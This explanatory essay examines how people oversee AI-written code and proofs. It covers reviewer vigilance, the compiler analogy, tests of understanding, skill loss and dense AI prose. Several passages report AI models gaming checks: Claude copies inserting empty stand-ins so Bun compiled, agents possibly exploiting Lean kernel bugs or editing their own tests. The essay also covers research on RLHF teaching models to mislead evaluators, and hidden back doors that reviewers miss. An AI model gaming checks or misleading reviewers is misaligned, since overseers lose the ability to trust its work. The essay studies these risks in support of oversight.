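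The company might still prefer the new model, and it could be right. The new model does ten times as much work, and the chance that any given change has an undetected flaw falls from 4% to about 1%. If each flaw costs the shop only a small refund, the extra work is worth it. But if one undetected flaw in a hundred irreversibly destroys payment records, the total number of flaws matters more than the rate, because the chance of at least one such loss in a month rises from about 33% to 63%.

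Reviewers can also choose changes by risk instead of at random, starting with code that touches payments or deletes data. To let only 40 flaws through under the new model, they would have to choose 200 changes that contain 60 of the 100 flaws. That means 30% of the changes they read would be flawed, compared with 1% of all changes. This might be possible if most flaws cluster in a few obviously risky places. But the two files behind the shop's double charges would not have stood out to anyone who didn't know how payments work.

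### Why rare errors are easy to miss

The calculation assumed that reviewers catch every flaw in what they read. Experiments on visual search suggest that people catch a smaller share of flaws as flaws become rarer. In 2005 the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for a tool among pictures of other objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who seldom find anything tend to give up on each image sooner.

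Some of these misses were accidental responses. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff showed in 2007 that the effect largely disappeared in a similar task when people could take back a response they had just given. But in 2009 Michael Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe found that people searching more complicated images of luggage still missed many rare targets when they could correct their responses.

Experts also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same images in a session where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%.

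The effect is too small to cancel out the benefit of fewer errors. In 1,000 images, the volunteers in the first experiment would have missed 16 tools if 10% of the images contained one, and 3 if 1% did. The share they missed nearly doubled, but there were only a tenth as many tools to miss. So reviewers still miss fewer mistakes in the same amount of work when a model is more accurate, even if they become less alert.

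More accurate output weakens human review as a second line of defense. This matters most for faults that do not become rarer as the model becomes more competent, such as a deliberately planted back door. A reviewer who has approved clean code for three months may be more likely to miss a back door than one who recently found an ordinary bug.

The exact percentages probably don't apply to code review. A searcher looking for a tool knows roughly what it looks like, but a fault in code can take almost any form. A code reviewer can also reason about where to look. Someone who knows how the payment system should behave may go straight to the line that records a charge, even if that line has rarely been wrong before. This is a reason to expect understanding to weaken the effect, but none of these experiments tested that.

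### Understanding in order to take part

The discussion so far treats understanding as a way to find mistakes. In the talk *Understanding is the new bottleneck*, Litt (2026), a design engineer at the software company Notion, considers this the weaker reason to understand what agents build, because whether code is correct is ultimately a yes-or-no question that agents are getting better at answering themselves. Litt's stronger reason is "to participate." A project takes many rounds of work with an agent, and a person needs a rich set of concepts about the system to think of what it should do next. Litt has built tools to help people acquire these concepts.

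The 3SUM proof is one example of participation. Years earlier, Vassilevska Williams had thought of essentially the approach that Claude used. It failed on the mathematical objects that Vassilevska Williams and a student, Shyan Akmal, tried, and Claude made it work with a different one. That earlier work left Vassilevska Williams unusually well prepared to see which parts of Claude's proof were unnecessary and how far the rest could be extended. The exponential-time hypothesis is another example, because within days of OpenAI's announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a follow-up proof that put simplicity ahead of the best possible bound.

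But AI systems can also take the next step. Claude helped shorten the Riemann proof and adapted OpenAI's October construction to solve the harder invariant subspace problem. If models can extend their own results, mathematics need not slow down when people don't understand them. The objection seems right on this point. Litt's argument gives people a reason to want to understand the results, but it does not show that progress stops when they don't.

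Who chooses the direction matters more for oversight. Mathematicians have long lists of problems they want solved, so a model can make progress on an agreed goal without anyone following its reasoning. A shop has no such list, so the engineer has to decide for herself whether to build refunds on the new retry code. Unless she understands that code, she can choose only among the options the agent describes, and the agent is in effect setting the shop's plans even if its descriptions are accurate.

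### Nobody reads machine code

The most common objection to reading AI output draws on the history of compilers, the programs that translate the source code people write into the machine code a processor runs. Early programmers worked with machine code directly. Today hardly anyone reads it, and software is better as a result. On this view, AI-written code is the next layer that people can stop reading.

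Compilers earned this trust partly because a programming language has a fixed specification that defines what each program means, so there is a definite answer to whether the compiler translated it correctly. The same compiler, given the same source code and settings, also normally produces the same machine code. If one user finds a bug, others can reproduce it, and one repair fixes it for everybody. Years of use by millions of people are therefore evidence of how the compiler will behave next time.

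The third condition is that a compiler's bugs are accidents. Its developers do not shape it by rewarding whatever passes its users' tests, so its bugs rarely fall exactly where those tests would miss them. People have good reason to worry when this condition fails. Ken Thompson, a creator of Unix, showed in 1984 how someone could alter a compiler so that it secretly put a back door into another program, with no trace in the source code of either.

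An AI agent working from a request in ordinary English meets none of the three conditions. "Make payment retries more reliable" describes thousands of different programs, some of which charge customers twice. The agent may write different code if it runs again or if the engineer rewords the request, and the developer may replace the model within months, so a good record with one task is weaker evidence about the next. Developers also train models by rewarding output that passes checks. The copies of Claude that filled Bun's functions with empty stand-ins did make the program compile, as instructed, but a compiler bug would rarely produce output that passes a check without doing the work.

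The missing conditions can come from outside the model, as they did for the Riemann proof. Mathlib provided a fixed statement, and the checkers behave repeatably and had not been trained to accept Claude's work. Even so, the checkers needed strengthening. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how AI models in 2026 became very good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel, the small program that every Lean proof has to pass. Some people worried that an agent might exploit such a bug instead of doing the mathematics, though Breitner had never seen an agent try this without being asked.

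The Lean developers responded by encouraging people to write more checkers, of which there are now 36, reasoning that a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. Breitner built one with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem. The checks on the Riemann proof also ran on an inert copy, so malicious code hidden in the original files could not have interfered. People can safely leave Claude's 17 million lines unread because they don't have to trust Claude to be confident in the theorem.

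Bun's rewrite comes fairly close to this standard because it had the old program to match. The overnight payment change falls far short of it, and an agent allowed to edit its tests can make them easier to pass.

The comparison also leaves out that programmers who stopped reading machine code still read source code, which specifies what the program will do. If they now stop reading source code as well, they are left with only their request to the AI system, which leaves most of the program's behavior unspecified. The nearest equivalent to a compiler would be an AI system that turned a complete specification into code and came with an independent way to check that the code matches the specification.

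In *software doesn't need to be readable anymore. it needs to be explainable*, Huntley (2026), a software developer who has not written code by hand for two years, argues instead that people don't have to be able to read code as long as an AI model can explain it to them. To demonstrate, Huntley presents a deliberately obscure function in the programming language Haskell and has a model explain it as if to a child, with a version in the simpler language Python. The explanation is clear and right on its main point, that the function puts the letters of a word in alphabetical order.

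One detail in the description of the Python version is wrong. The code goes through the letters repeatedly, swapping neighbors that are out of order. According to the description, each pass also reports whether anything moved, in a value the code calls "moved," but that value is true when nothing moved. The error does no harm to a reader who only wants to know what the function is for. But if a programmer trusted the description and wrote a new loop that continues while "moved" is true, the loop would stop after the first pass that moved a letter, often with the word still out of order. Testing the original function would not reveal the error, because the function works, so someone has to compare the description with the code to find it.

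## How to tell whether an overseer has understood

Someone who reads the explanation of Huntley's function will probably feel that they understand the function, whether or not they notice the mistake about "moved," so the feeling is weak evidence of understanding. An organization can test its overseers instead, though people can pass any of the usual tests for reasons other than understanding.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

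In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed that people easily overestimate their understanding. In their study, described in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants rated how well they understood how 48 things work, such as zippers and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated themselves again, their ratings were lower.

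People overestimate how much detail they can give when explaining how something works. Rozenblit and Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth. They found a larger overestimate for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Later studies found the illusion in experts as well as novices.

Part of the reason may be that people confuse knowing how to use a thing with knowing how its parts work, as *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests. Anyone who can zip up a jacket feels familiar with zippers. The engineer at the online shop knows that the new code retries failed payments, and she could easily mistake this for knowing how it retries them.

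Good explanations can strengthen the illusion of understanding. Learners are especially likely to overestimate their understanding when someone explains a thing to them, according to *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, and an agent's half-page summary is such an explanation. Fluent text probably adds to the effect, because nothing in it makes readers stop and notice that they are lost. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which people took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* points out that people may also feel they know whatever they could easily ask an AI system.

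Still, the feeling of understanding is somewhat informative. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, participants who rated their understanding of a program one point higher on a five-point scale took about 20% less time to find each planted fault. But 18 of 33 participants gave the same rating for the program they wrote themselves and the one they produced with AI, although participants on average found fewer faults in the one produced with AI.

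### Four tests on four lines of code

Suppose the overnight change to the shop's payment system contains this function, written in the programming language Python:

```python
def wait_before_retry(failures, reason):
    if reason == "declined" or failures > 3:
        return None
    return min(60 * 2 ** failures, 300)
```

The function returns the number of seconds the shop should wait before it tries a failed payment again. It takes the number of attempts that have failed so far and the reason the last one failed. The wait is 120 seconds after the first failure and 240 after the second. After the third it would be 480, but the last line limits it to 300. After a fourth failure, or as soon as the bank declines the card, the function returns "None" and the shop stops trying.

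The quickest test is to ask the engineer what the function does with a new input, chosen so that a misunderstanding would change her answer. If she has noticed that the wait doubles but overlooked the limit, she will still correctly answer 240 for two failures, and her mistake will show only when she is asked about three and wrongly answers 480.

But she could also get both answers right by doing the arithmetic line by line, without knowing why the shop waits. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this happens. In its experiment, 54 computer science students built a small game website with either an AI agent that edited the code directly or a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so that the students had to write or adapt the code themselves. Students who used the agent did worse on three of four kinds of question about their own code. The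 exception was questions that showed them a snippet and asked how the website would behave if the snippet changed, which anyone who knows the language well can probably work out on the spot.

A second test is to plant an error and see whether the engineer finds it. Changing "> 3" to ">= 3" makes the shop give up one attempt too early. The altered line looks normal, so she can find the error only if she knows how many attempts the shop is supposed to make. Oertel and colleagues' participants found 88.5% of such faults in code they had written, 80% in code they had produced with AI and 66.9% in code they had never seen. They therefore understood the code they had produced with AI a good deal better than a stranger would have.

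Memory may explain some of that difference. Participants said they had found 59% of the faults in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34% in the AI-assisted code. Oertel and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be sure the test measures comprehension. Planted errors also reveal little about whether people would notice omissions. An engineer could find every altered symbol and never notice that the shop may retry a payment the bank has taken but not yet confirmed.

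Organizations can use planted errors during ordinary work too. Mitchell and colleagues suggest hiding known mistakes in agents' output and giving reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or more training. A miss in that setting could mean that the reviewer was tired rather than ignorant.

The engineer could instead close the file and explain the function from memory. If she says "It makes retries more reliable," she is only repeating the agent's summary. A better explanation would be that the shop waits longer before each retry so that an overloaded bank can recover, and stops when the bank declines the card because asking again is unlikely to help. Of the four tests, only this one directly checks whether she knows the reasons. Trying to explain also corrects her view of what she knows, as it did for Rozenblit and Keil's participants.

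The weakness of asking overseers to explain code is that articulate people can invent reasons. If the code sets a limit of 300 seconds and doesn't include the reason, a confident explanation of that limit might be a guess. Whoever marks the explanation has to know the right answer, and marking free text is harder than counting faults. Follow-up questions help, which is one argument for oral examinations of developers.

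Finally, the engineer could try to change the function. Suppose the shop decides to wait at least a day between attempts. If she has overlooked the limit, she may replace 60 with 86,400, the number of seconds in a day. The function will then return 300 every time, so the shop will try again after five minutes.

She might discover this by running the code and then fix it by trial and error, so success doesn't prove that she understood the function beforehand. Success can also reflect the quality of the code. In a second task, Balepur and colleagues asked their students to extend their websites without the agent. Those who had used the agent earlier did about as well as the others, despite understanding their code much less, because they started from more complete websites. When the researchers adjusted for this head start, the students who had used the chatbot did better.

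The best test depends on what the overseer has to do. Planted errors suit someone who has to catch mistakes, and a trial change suits someone who will maintain the code. To test whether an overseer would notice unwanted aims, the examiner should plant a shortcut, such as a quietly weakened software test, rather than an ordinary mistake. All four methods work well on four lines of code, but with 12,000 lines an examiner can only sample separate functions, which doesn't test whether the overseer understands how they interact.

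### When models learn what reviewers accept

Even a good test can become misleading if developers train a model on the results. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied whether training on human ratings makes a model's mistakes harder to spot. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technical name for this kind of training.)

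The study used two small language models, one for each task. In the reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right, after seeing the model's argument for one of them. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and they could run it and write their own tests. The evaluators didn't know whether an output came from before or after training.

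For the reading task, the training reward came from a model that imitated human judgments, either of similar answers and arguments or of chatbot replies in general. For the programming task, Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. They chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

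| Task and source of the reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after training | Share of wrong outputs accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, the models were barely more accurate, but evaluators approved their work 6 to 14 percentage points more often. In one version of the reading task, evaluators did worse than chance. They spent slightly longer on programs after the training than before, 558 seconds rather than 540, so laziness doesn't explain their mistakes. The wrong programs had become more tangled, so evaluators wrote tests instead of following the logic, and some of these programs passed every test they wrote.

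Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the original code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the result. The bugs made the training unrealistic and especially easy for a model to exploit. When the reviewers corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. In a version posted on the forum LessWrong, they say they don't dispute the general idea that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

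The original numbers are therefore poor evidence about what ordinary training does to models. They are still evidence about people, because real evaluators accepted many wrong outputs, sometimes with full confidence. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after training on human feedback, a model received the top rating for more than 80% of its answers, and on one benchmark it used more empty rhetoric, weasel words and unverified claims. But an increase in misleading language doesn't show that readers judge the answers less accurately.

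Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which tired overseers approve whatever is easy to skim, developers treat the approvals as a sign of quality, and the next model produces more work that is easy to skim. They present this as a risk and have not measured it. This risk is a good reason to keep planted errors and similar checks separate from the ratings that train a model.

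### How overseers lose practice

An overseer who passes every test today may fail them in two years. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, used industrial plant operators to explain why. An operator who once controlled the plant by hand now watches a computer do it, and takes over when something goes wrong. But manual skill fades without use, and people find it harder to recall knowledge they rarely need. The operator is therefore out of practice when the plant is behaving strangely and controlling it requires more skill than usual.

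The first people to monitor automated plants can cope because they used to do the work themselves. Bainbridge worried that the plants were "riding on their skills," and that later operators would never acquire them. Classroom teaching was unlikely to provide these skills, because people develop this kind of knowledge by using it and seeing what happens.

Operators also need to know what is happening now. In manually controlled plants, some operators arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An engineer who opens an agent's change in the morning has no such feel for what happened overnight.

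Bainbridge's most pessimistic point is that if a company uses a computer because human judgment isn't good enough for certain decisions, it can hardly rely on human judgment to say which of the computer's decisions to accept. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," Bainbridge wrote. That is too strong for work that is easier to check than to produce, such as a formal proof, but it applies much better to a design decision, where checking takes nearly the same knowledge as deciding.

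Bainbridge proposed that operators practice, either by controlling the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or by using a simulator. Operators of the most reliable systems might need the most training, because they see the fewest failures. For the engineer, practice could mean regularly writing some payment code herself and diagnosing old faults without help.

### A trial with 52 programmers

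Bainbridge's concern about later generations is now easier to test, because researchers can watch people learn with and without AI. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 52 programmers, most of them freelancers or professional developers. All used Python regularly, but none had used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two small exercises with it. Half had access to a chat assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

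Anthropic reports in its summary of the trial that the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. The difference was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors. The AI group ran into fewer errors, typically one per person compared with three, and so had less practice resolving them. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, partly because some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

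Scores varied greatly with how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted nearly everyone in the AI group into six patterns of use.

| How participants used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
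| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so those who asked questions may have been more curious or more able. Still, people who let the assistant write the code could score well if they then worked to understand it. Typing out the assistant's code by hand instead of pasting it made no noticeable difference to the score.

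Shen and Tamkin expected agents to reduce learning further, because agents require even less of the user. Balepur and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Among the students who used their agent, those who accepted its changes without looking averaged 62% on comprehension, and those who approved them file by file averaged 78%. Both groups scored below the average for students who used the chatbot. The students who approved changes file by file also tended to know more about web development already, which probably explains some of their advantage.

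AI can also improve people's skills if they still do the work themselves. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews a trial with about a thousand high-school students, in which an ordinary GPT-4 tutor raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered scores by 17% on a later exam taken without AI. In another trial, however, 968 people practiced empathic communication while an AI system assessed and guided them, and they improved substantially on most measures.

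### Comprehension debt

A team can lose its understanding of its code without anyone deciding to give it up. The result is comprehension debt, working code that nobody responsible for it understands. The term extends technical debt, the extra work that shortcuts in code create later. Osmani (2026) observes in *Comprehension Debt* that people usually notice technical debt, for example when builds slow down and every change becomes awkward. Comprehension debt can grow while the code looks clean and all the tests pass.

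Cognitive debt means nearly the same thing. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis et al., 2026) defines it as the gap between what a person or team understands and what their present or future work requires them to understand. By this definition, a throwaway prototype that nobody understands creates little debt, but one poorly understood function that handles refunds may create a lot. Other researchers use the term for a decline in people's own engagement and skills, which can happen even if a colleague understands the system perfectly.

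The software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey coached a student team that, after seven or eight weeks, could no longer make simple changes without breaking something (quoted in Willison, 2026). The students blamed messy code, but the deeper problem was that none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together. They would have failed two of the four tests, explaining the system and changing it. *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (Ahmad, 2026) reports similar experiences from students' project diaries. One student had trouble following even the simplest syntax when they needed to change the code.

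Some professional teams deal with the debt by giving maintenance back to AI. "People cannot understand the code, so we let AI inspect it," a participant said in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* This works as long as the AI system can find the fault, but it doesn't improve the team's understanding of the code.

The amount of AI-written code is a poor measure of comprehension debt. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) argues that people can delegate heavily and keep the debt low if they check, explain and maintain the results, while a single opaque but critical part can create a lot of it. A better approach is to test people on the parts whose failure would do the most harm, and to repeat the tests because people forget things and leave the team.

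### Skills people may no longer need

Perhaps people lose only the skills they no longer need, as happened with machine code. Willison, who has got lost in projects with AI-written features, agrees that for simple code it often doesn't matter if nobody knows the details. The drawbacks can also be small. When participants in Oertel and colleagues' study wrote a small program with AI, they finished about ten minutes faster and later spent only 30 seconds longer looking for faults in it, though they missed more of them.

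Shen and Tamkin accept part of this argument. They expect remembering syntax to matter less, and they left code-writing questions out of their quiz. They tested whether people could read code, understand its concepts and find errors, all of which an overseer of AI-written code needs to do. The 17-point difference is therefore hard to dismiss as the loss of an obsolete skill.

Bainbridge's argument also shows that how often people use a skill is a bad guide to whether they need it. The engineer may have to trace a double charge only once a year, but on that day the shop depends on her. The skill would become unnecessary only if something else could reliably do the job in the cases where the AI system fails.

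A related objection is that people will learn how far to trust AI systems, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorize in the middle of a long plan. This reply is strong for agents that act on live systems but weaker for finished code, which a reviewer with enough time can examine before it runs.

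The trials are much better evidence about learners than about experts. Shen and Tamkin's participants were all new to the Trio library and took the quiz within about an hour of first seeing it, so the trial measured how much they failed to learn and didn't test whether people lose knowledge they already have. More than half had at least seven years of programming experience, and at every level of experience those without AI scored higher on average. The trial also used a 2024 model in a chat window, and no participant's job depended on knowing the library.

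An engineer who has run payment systems for ten years starts with far more knowledge. Balepur and colleagues found that students with stronger backgrounds understood more of their code even when an agent wrote it, which suggests expertise offers some protection. Researchers would have to test the same experts before and after a year or more of mostly approving agents' work to find out how long that protection lasts.

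## Why text written by AI models is hard to read

Even an engineer with ten years of experience in payment systems can struggle to understand an agent's half-page summary if each sentence contains too much information. Users of coding agents have nicknamed this style "Claudish." In the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, the computer scientist Yuntian Deng describes it as very concise statements about fairly complicated relationships, using compact technical vocabulary such as "gated on" and "load-bearing."

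In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) tried to find out what makes AI-generated text difficult and where the difficulty comes from. They counted features that earlier experiments had linked to slower reading or misunderstanding, but did not test readers themselves. Their results therefore show how often AI text contains known obstacles, but not how much people fail to understand.

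### Six features that cost readers effort

The examples below are invented and come from the online shop.

| Feature | Dense example | Plainer version | Why the dense version takes effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object relative clause (the noun is the object of the verb in the clause after it) | The refund the customer requested failed. | The customer requested a refund, but it failed. | Readers have to hold "the refund" in mind until "requested" shows how it fits in. Without "that," nothing marks the start of the clause. |
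| Long dependency (a wide gap between words that belong together) | The record of the first payment attempt from the customer's old card disappears. | The shop loses its record of the first time the customer tried to pay with the old card. | Ten words separate "record" from "disappears," which strains working memory. |
| Stacked nouns (three or more in a row) | Check the payment retry failure log. | Check the log of retries that failed. | The nouns can group in several ways. This could also be a log of failed payments that are waiting for a retry. |
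| Noun used as a verb | Ledger the refund first. | Record the refund in the ledger first. | Readers take "ledger" for a noun and then have to reinterpret it. |
| Inanimate subject with a verb that normally needs a living one | The retry code forgets the first charge. | The retry code doesn't check whether the first charge went through. | "Forgets" could also mean that the code deletes the record of the charge. |
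| Rare word sequence | The update adds quiet refunds. | The update refunds customers without sending them an email. | People read a word more slowly when the words before it don't lead them to expect it. |

People use all of these too, and none is a mistake. Most save words, which raises the text's information density (how much information each word carries). The reader then has to supply what the writer left out, and may get it wrong.

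### The texts and the comparisons

Clark and colleagues collected text from 14 models. Nine were at or near the frontier: four Claude models, three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and two models that anyone can download, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. The other five were small open models from the Llama and Olmo families, at different stages of training.

In the chat setting, 12 of the models each held ten conversations on topics such as learning the guitar at 40 or getting a first dog, with another AI model playing the human user. In the coding setting, the nine leading models each looked for bugs in five real open-source projects and answered questions from a simulated owner who didn't know every part of the code. The researchers analyzed only the model's message to the owner at the end of each turn, which resembles the summary the engineer reads in the morning. In the essay setting, each of the 14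 models wrote ten essays on each of seven school assignments, 980 in total.

The human text used for comparison was, for chat, film and television subtitles; for coding, text from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange; and for essays, 2,934 highly rated essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. The essays allow the fairest comparison because students and models wrote on the same assignments. Subtitles are mostly short spoken lines, so a model explaining whether to rent or buy a home would probably use denser sentences than a film character, even if it wrote exactly as a person would.

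Models might also write dense sentences simply because the content is complicated. Clark and colleagues controlled for meaning with round-trip translation, in which a program translates each sentence into Japanese and back into English. This changes the wording but keeps the content roughly the same. If "Ledger the refund first" comes back as "Record the refund in the ledger first," the content evidently did not require using a noun as a verb.

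A weakness of this control is that translation programs favor common phrases, so they would remove some unusual wording from anyone's text. Translation changed the Llama models' text little, so it does not strip these features out of everything. Putting the student essays through the same process would show how much it removes from human writing.

### Which models use these features most

All nine leading models used rare word sequences more often than the students did, and more often paired inanimate subjects with verbs that normally need a living one. In conversation, the writing of most of the nine also had longer gaps between grammatically linked words, more stacked nouns and more object relative clauses without "that" than the human text. But good student essays are a modest standard, since adult professionals might also use rare word sequences more often than a 15-year-old.

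In all three settings, nearly all the leading models used rare word sequences more often than the translated versions did. The same was largely true of nouns used as verbs, inanimate subjects and object relative clauses without "that." The models used fewer object relative clauses with "that" than the translations did, which suggests that they tend to skip optional words. Stacked nouns and long dependencies were more common in the models' text than in the translations for chat and coding, but mostly not for the essays.

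Differences were generally smaller in the essays. Each essay answered a single prompt, and Clark and colleagues suspect that models compress their writing more in long exchanges. If so, the problem would be worst in long sessions with coding agents, where an overseer most needs to follow what the model writes.

The three Olmo models provide the best clue to the cause because they are the same size but were trained differently. The base version, which had only learned to continue text, differed least from its translations. The version trained to follow instructions differed more, and the version trained to reason differed most, as much as the frontier models did. A model therefore doesn't have to be large to write this way, and later training seems to matter a great deal.

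Claude Opus 5.5 shows that developers can reverse the trend. Clark and colleagues compared it with its predecessor, Opus 5, on seven measures, including two of rare word sequences, in each of the three settings. Opus 5.5 scored lower in 19 of the 21 comparisons. In eight, the two models' 95% intervals did not overlap.

*AI写作特征减少* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports an analysis by Arena, a service that compares AI models, that also found a change between the two models. The average sentence shrank from 12.1 words to 10.0, while the average reply grew from 453 words to 481. This fits the idea that plainer writing needs more words overall. However, the new model also used about 95% fewer dashes, and replacing dashes with full stops would also shorten sentences.

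The marketing agency Graphite compared articles by ten models with human articles on 9,974 matched topics. Franzen (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* that Opus 5.5's overall word use was 19% closer to human writing than Opus 5's. It still used 2,548 words, phrases and sentence patterns at least twice as often as people did. But Graphite's *AI Tells* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had moved further from human word use. These figures measure resemblance to human writing, which is not quite the same as ease of reading.

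### An experiment with a length penalty

Clark and colleagues attribute the dense style to how models are trained. People's language has developed under pressure to be understood, and a model trained only on human text learns language shaped by that pressure. Training on verifiable rewards then reinforces correct answers whether or not anyone can follow them. Because a model can handle only a limited amount of text at once, there may also be an advantage in saying more with fewer words, which could condense its reasoning text too. Training on human ratings is a less likely cause, since raters tend to favor longer answers.

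To test part of this explanation, the researchers took a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and trained it to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. Each event allowed at least two correct versions, such as "He knew the answer was wrong" and "He knew that the answer was wrong." The reward for a sentence was

reward = c × f − λ × n

Here c is 1 if the sentence expresses the event correctly and 0 if not, f is 1 if the format is right and 0 if not, n is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words), and λ is the penalty per token. Suppose λ is 0.03. Counting the full stop, the shorter sentence has seven tokens and earns 0.79, while the longer one has eight and earns 0.76.

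For each event, the model wrote 16 sentences. Training then made sentences with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. It ran for 500 steps, with eight events per step. The researchers tried four values of λ, from zero to 0.1. They ran each value three times with a restraint that kept the model close to its original behavior and three times without it.

The restraint also makes it possible to calculate how far a penalty should push the model. If β is the strength of the restraint and the short version saves Δ tokens, then at the optimum the odds of choosing the short version rise by a factor of

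e^(λΔ/β)

The experiment set β to 0.04. At that value, if the short version saves one token and the model originally used each version half the time, a penalty of 0.01 would raise its use of the short version to 56%, and a penalty of 0.1 would raise it to 92%.

In the runs without the restraint, any penalty led the model to leave out "that" in more than 98% of correct sentences, in both constructions where the word was optional. With the restraint, its preference for leaving the word out grew more gradually as the penalty rose. Human writers sometimes include "that" and sometimes omit it, and they are more likely to include it when what follows is hard to predict.

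The model also became more likely to leave out "that" in some constructions that were not in the training material, such as "sure that" and "so that." The habit spread much less to unrelated constructions. Of the four that the researchers tested, only the choice between "the old house's roof" and "the roof of the old house" shifted with the penalty, and only without the restraint.

The experiment shows that a small penalty on length can change a model's grammar without anyone telling it to write densely. The penalty consistently pushed the model towards brevity. When the researchers rewarded correctness alone, with no penalty or restraint, the model's preference for the short version varied between 0% and 100% from run to run.

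It is much less certain that the same thing happened to frontier models. The researchers added the penalty themselves, so their result doesn't show how strong such a pressure is in commercial training. The experiment was also about small grammatical choices. "He knew the answer was wrong" is easy to read without "that", and learning to drop the word is a much smaller change than learning to write "payment retry failure log."

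Jackson Kernion, an Anthropic engineer who works on Claude's fine-tuning, gives a related explanation, which IT之家 reports in *Anthropic工程师解释为何Claude写作变差* (2026). Kernion says that later Claude models concentrated on mathematics and code, and were also trained heavily in writing technical explanations for other AI models. Those models have far more working memory than people do, so Claude learned a style that suits them but is too dense for people. Kernion argues that the more a developer trains on mathematics and code, the more it has to reward explanations that people find easy to read. Kernion thinks Anthropic found a better balance in Opus 5.5.

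Kernion's testimony and the Olmo results are good evidence that some training works against clarity, but they don't establish that a reward for brevity is the main reason. A model trained to write for other AI systems could become just as hard to follow without any penalty on length.

### What happens to readers

Two other studies come closer to measuring the effect on readers. Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, had GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite 496 human news articles without adding or omitting anything substantial. They then predicted how long people would take to read each version, using a program that had learned from eye-tracking recordings how long people look at each word. No one read the articles for the study.

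The AI versions were 2.7% shorter on average and had a slightly lower predicted reading time, 115.6 seconds instead of 117.1. But the predicted time per word was 1.6% higher, at 233.4 milliseconds instead of 229.9. The AI versions used longer and less common words. Time per word tended to increase most in the articles that the model shortened most.

Part of that increase may come from removing short, easy words such as "that" and "of," which raises the average time per word even if none of the remaining words has become harder. The program's estimate for a single text is also typically off by about 15 milliseconds per word, over four times the difference between the two versions. Random errors largely cancel out over 496 pairs, but the program was trained on data from people reading human writing, so its estimates for AI text could be consistently too high or too low.

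In the rewritten articles, each word was on average easier to predict from everything before it, which seems to contradict Clark and colleagues, who found less predictable wording. But they looked at only two or three words at a time, and an uncommon phrase can be easy to predict from the rest of an article. A model rewriting a journalist's article also has a human text to follow, unlike an agent summarizing its own work.

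In *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026) analyzed more than 84,000 conversations about finance and health that people had with ChatGPT and Gemini between July and October 2025. As signs of difficulty, they looked for users repeating or rephrasing an earlier request, or asking for clarification because a reply was confusing.

The researchers measured information density as the ratio of nouns, verbs and adjectives to other words. Density alone did not predict either sign of difficulty. In the finance conversations, longer replies went with more requests for clarification when density was high and fewer when it was low, perhaps because the extra words in the less dense replies helped explain the content. The health conversations did not show this pattern.

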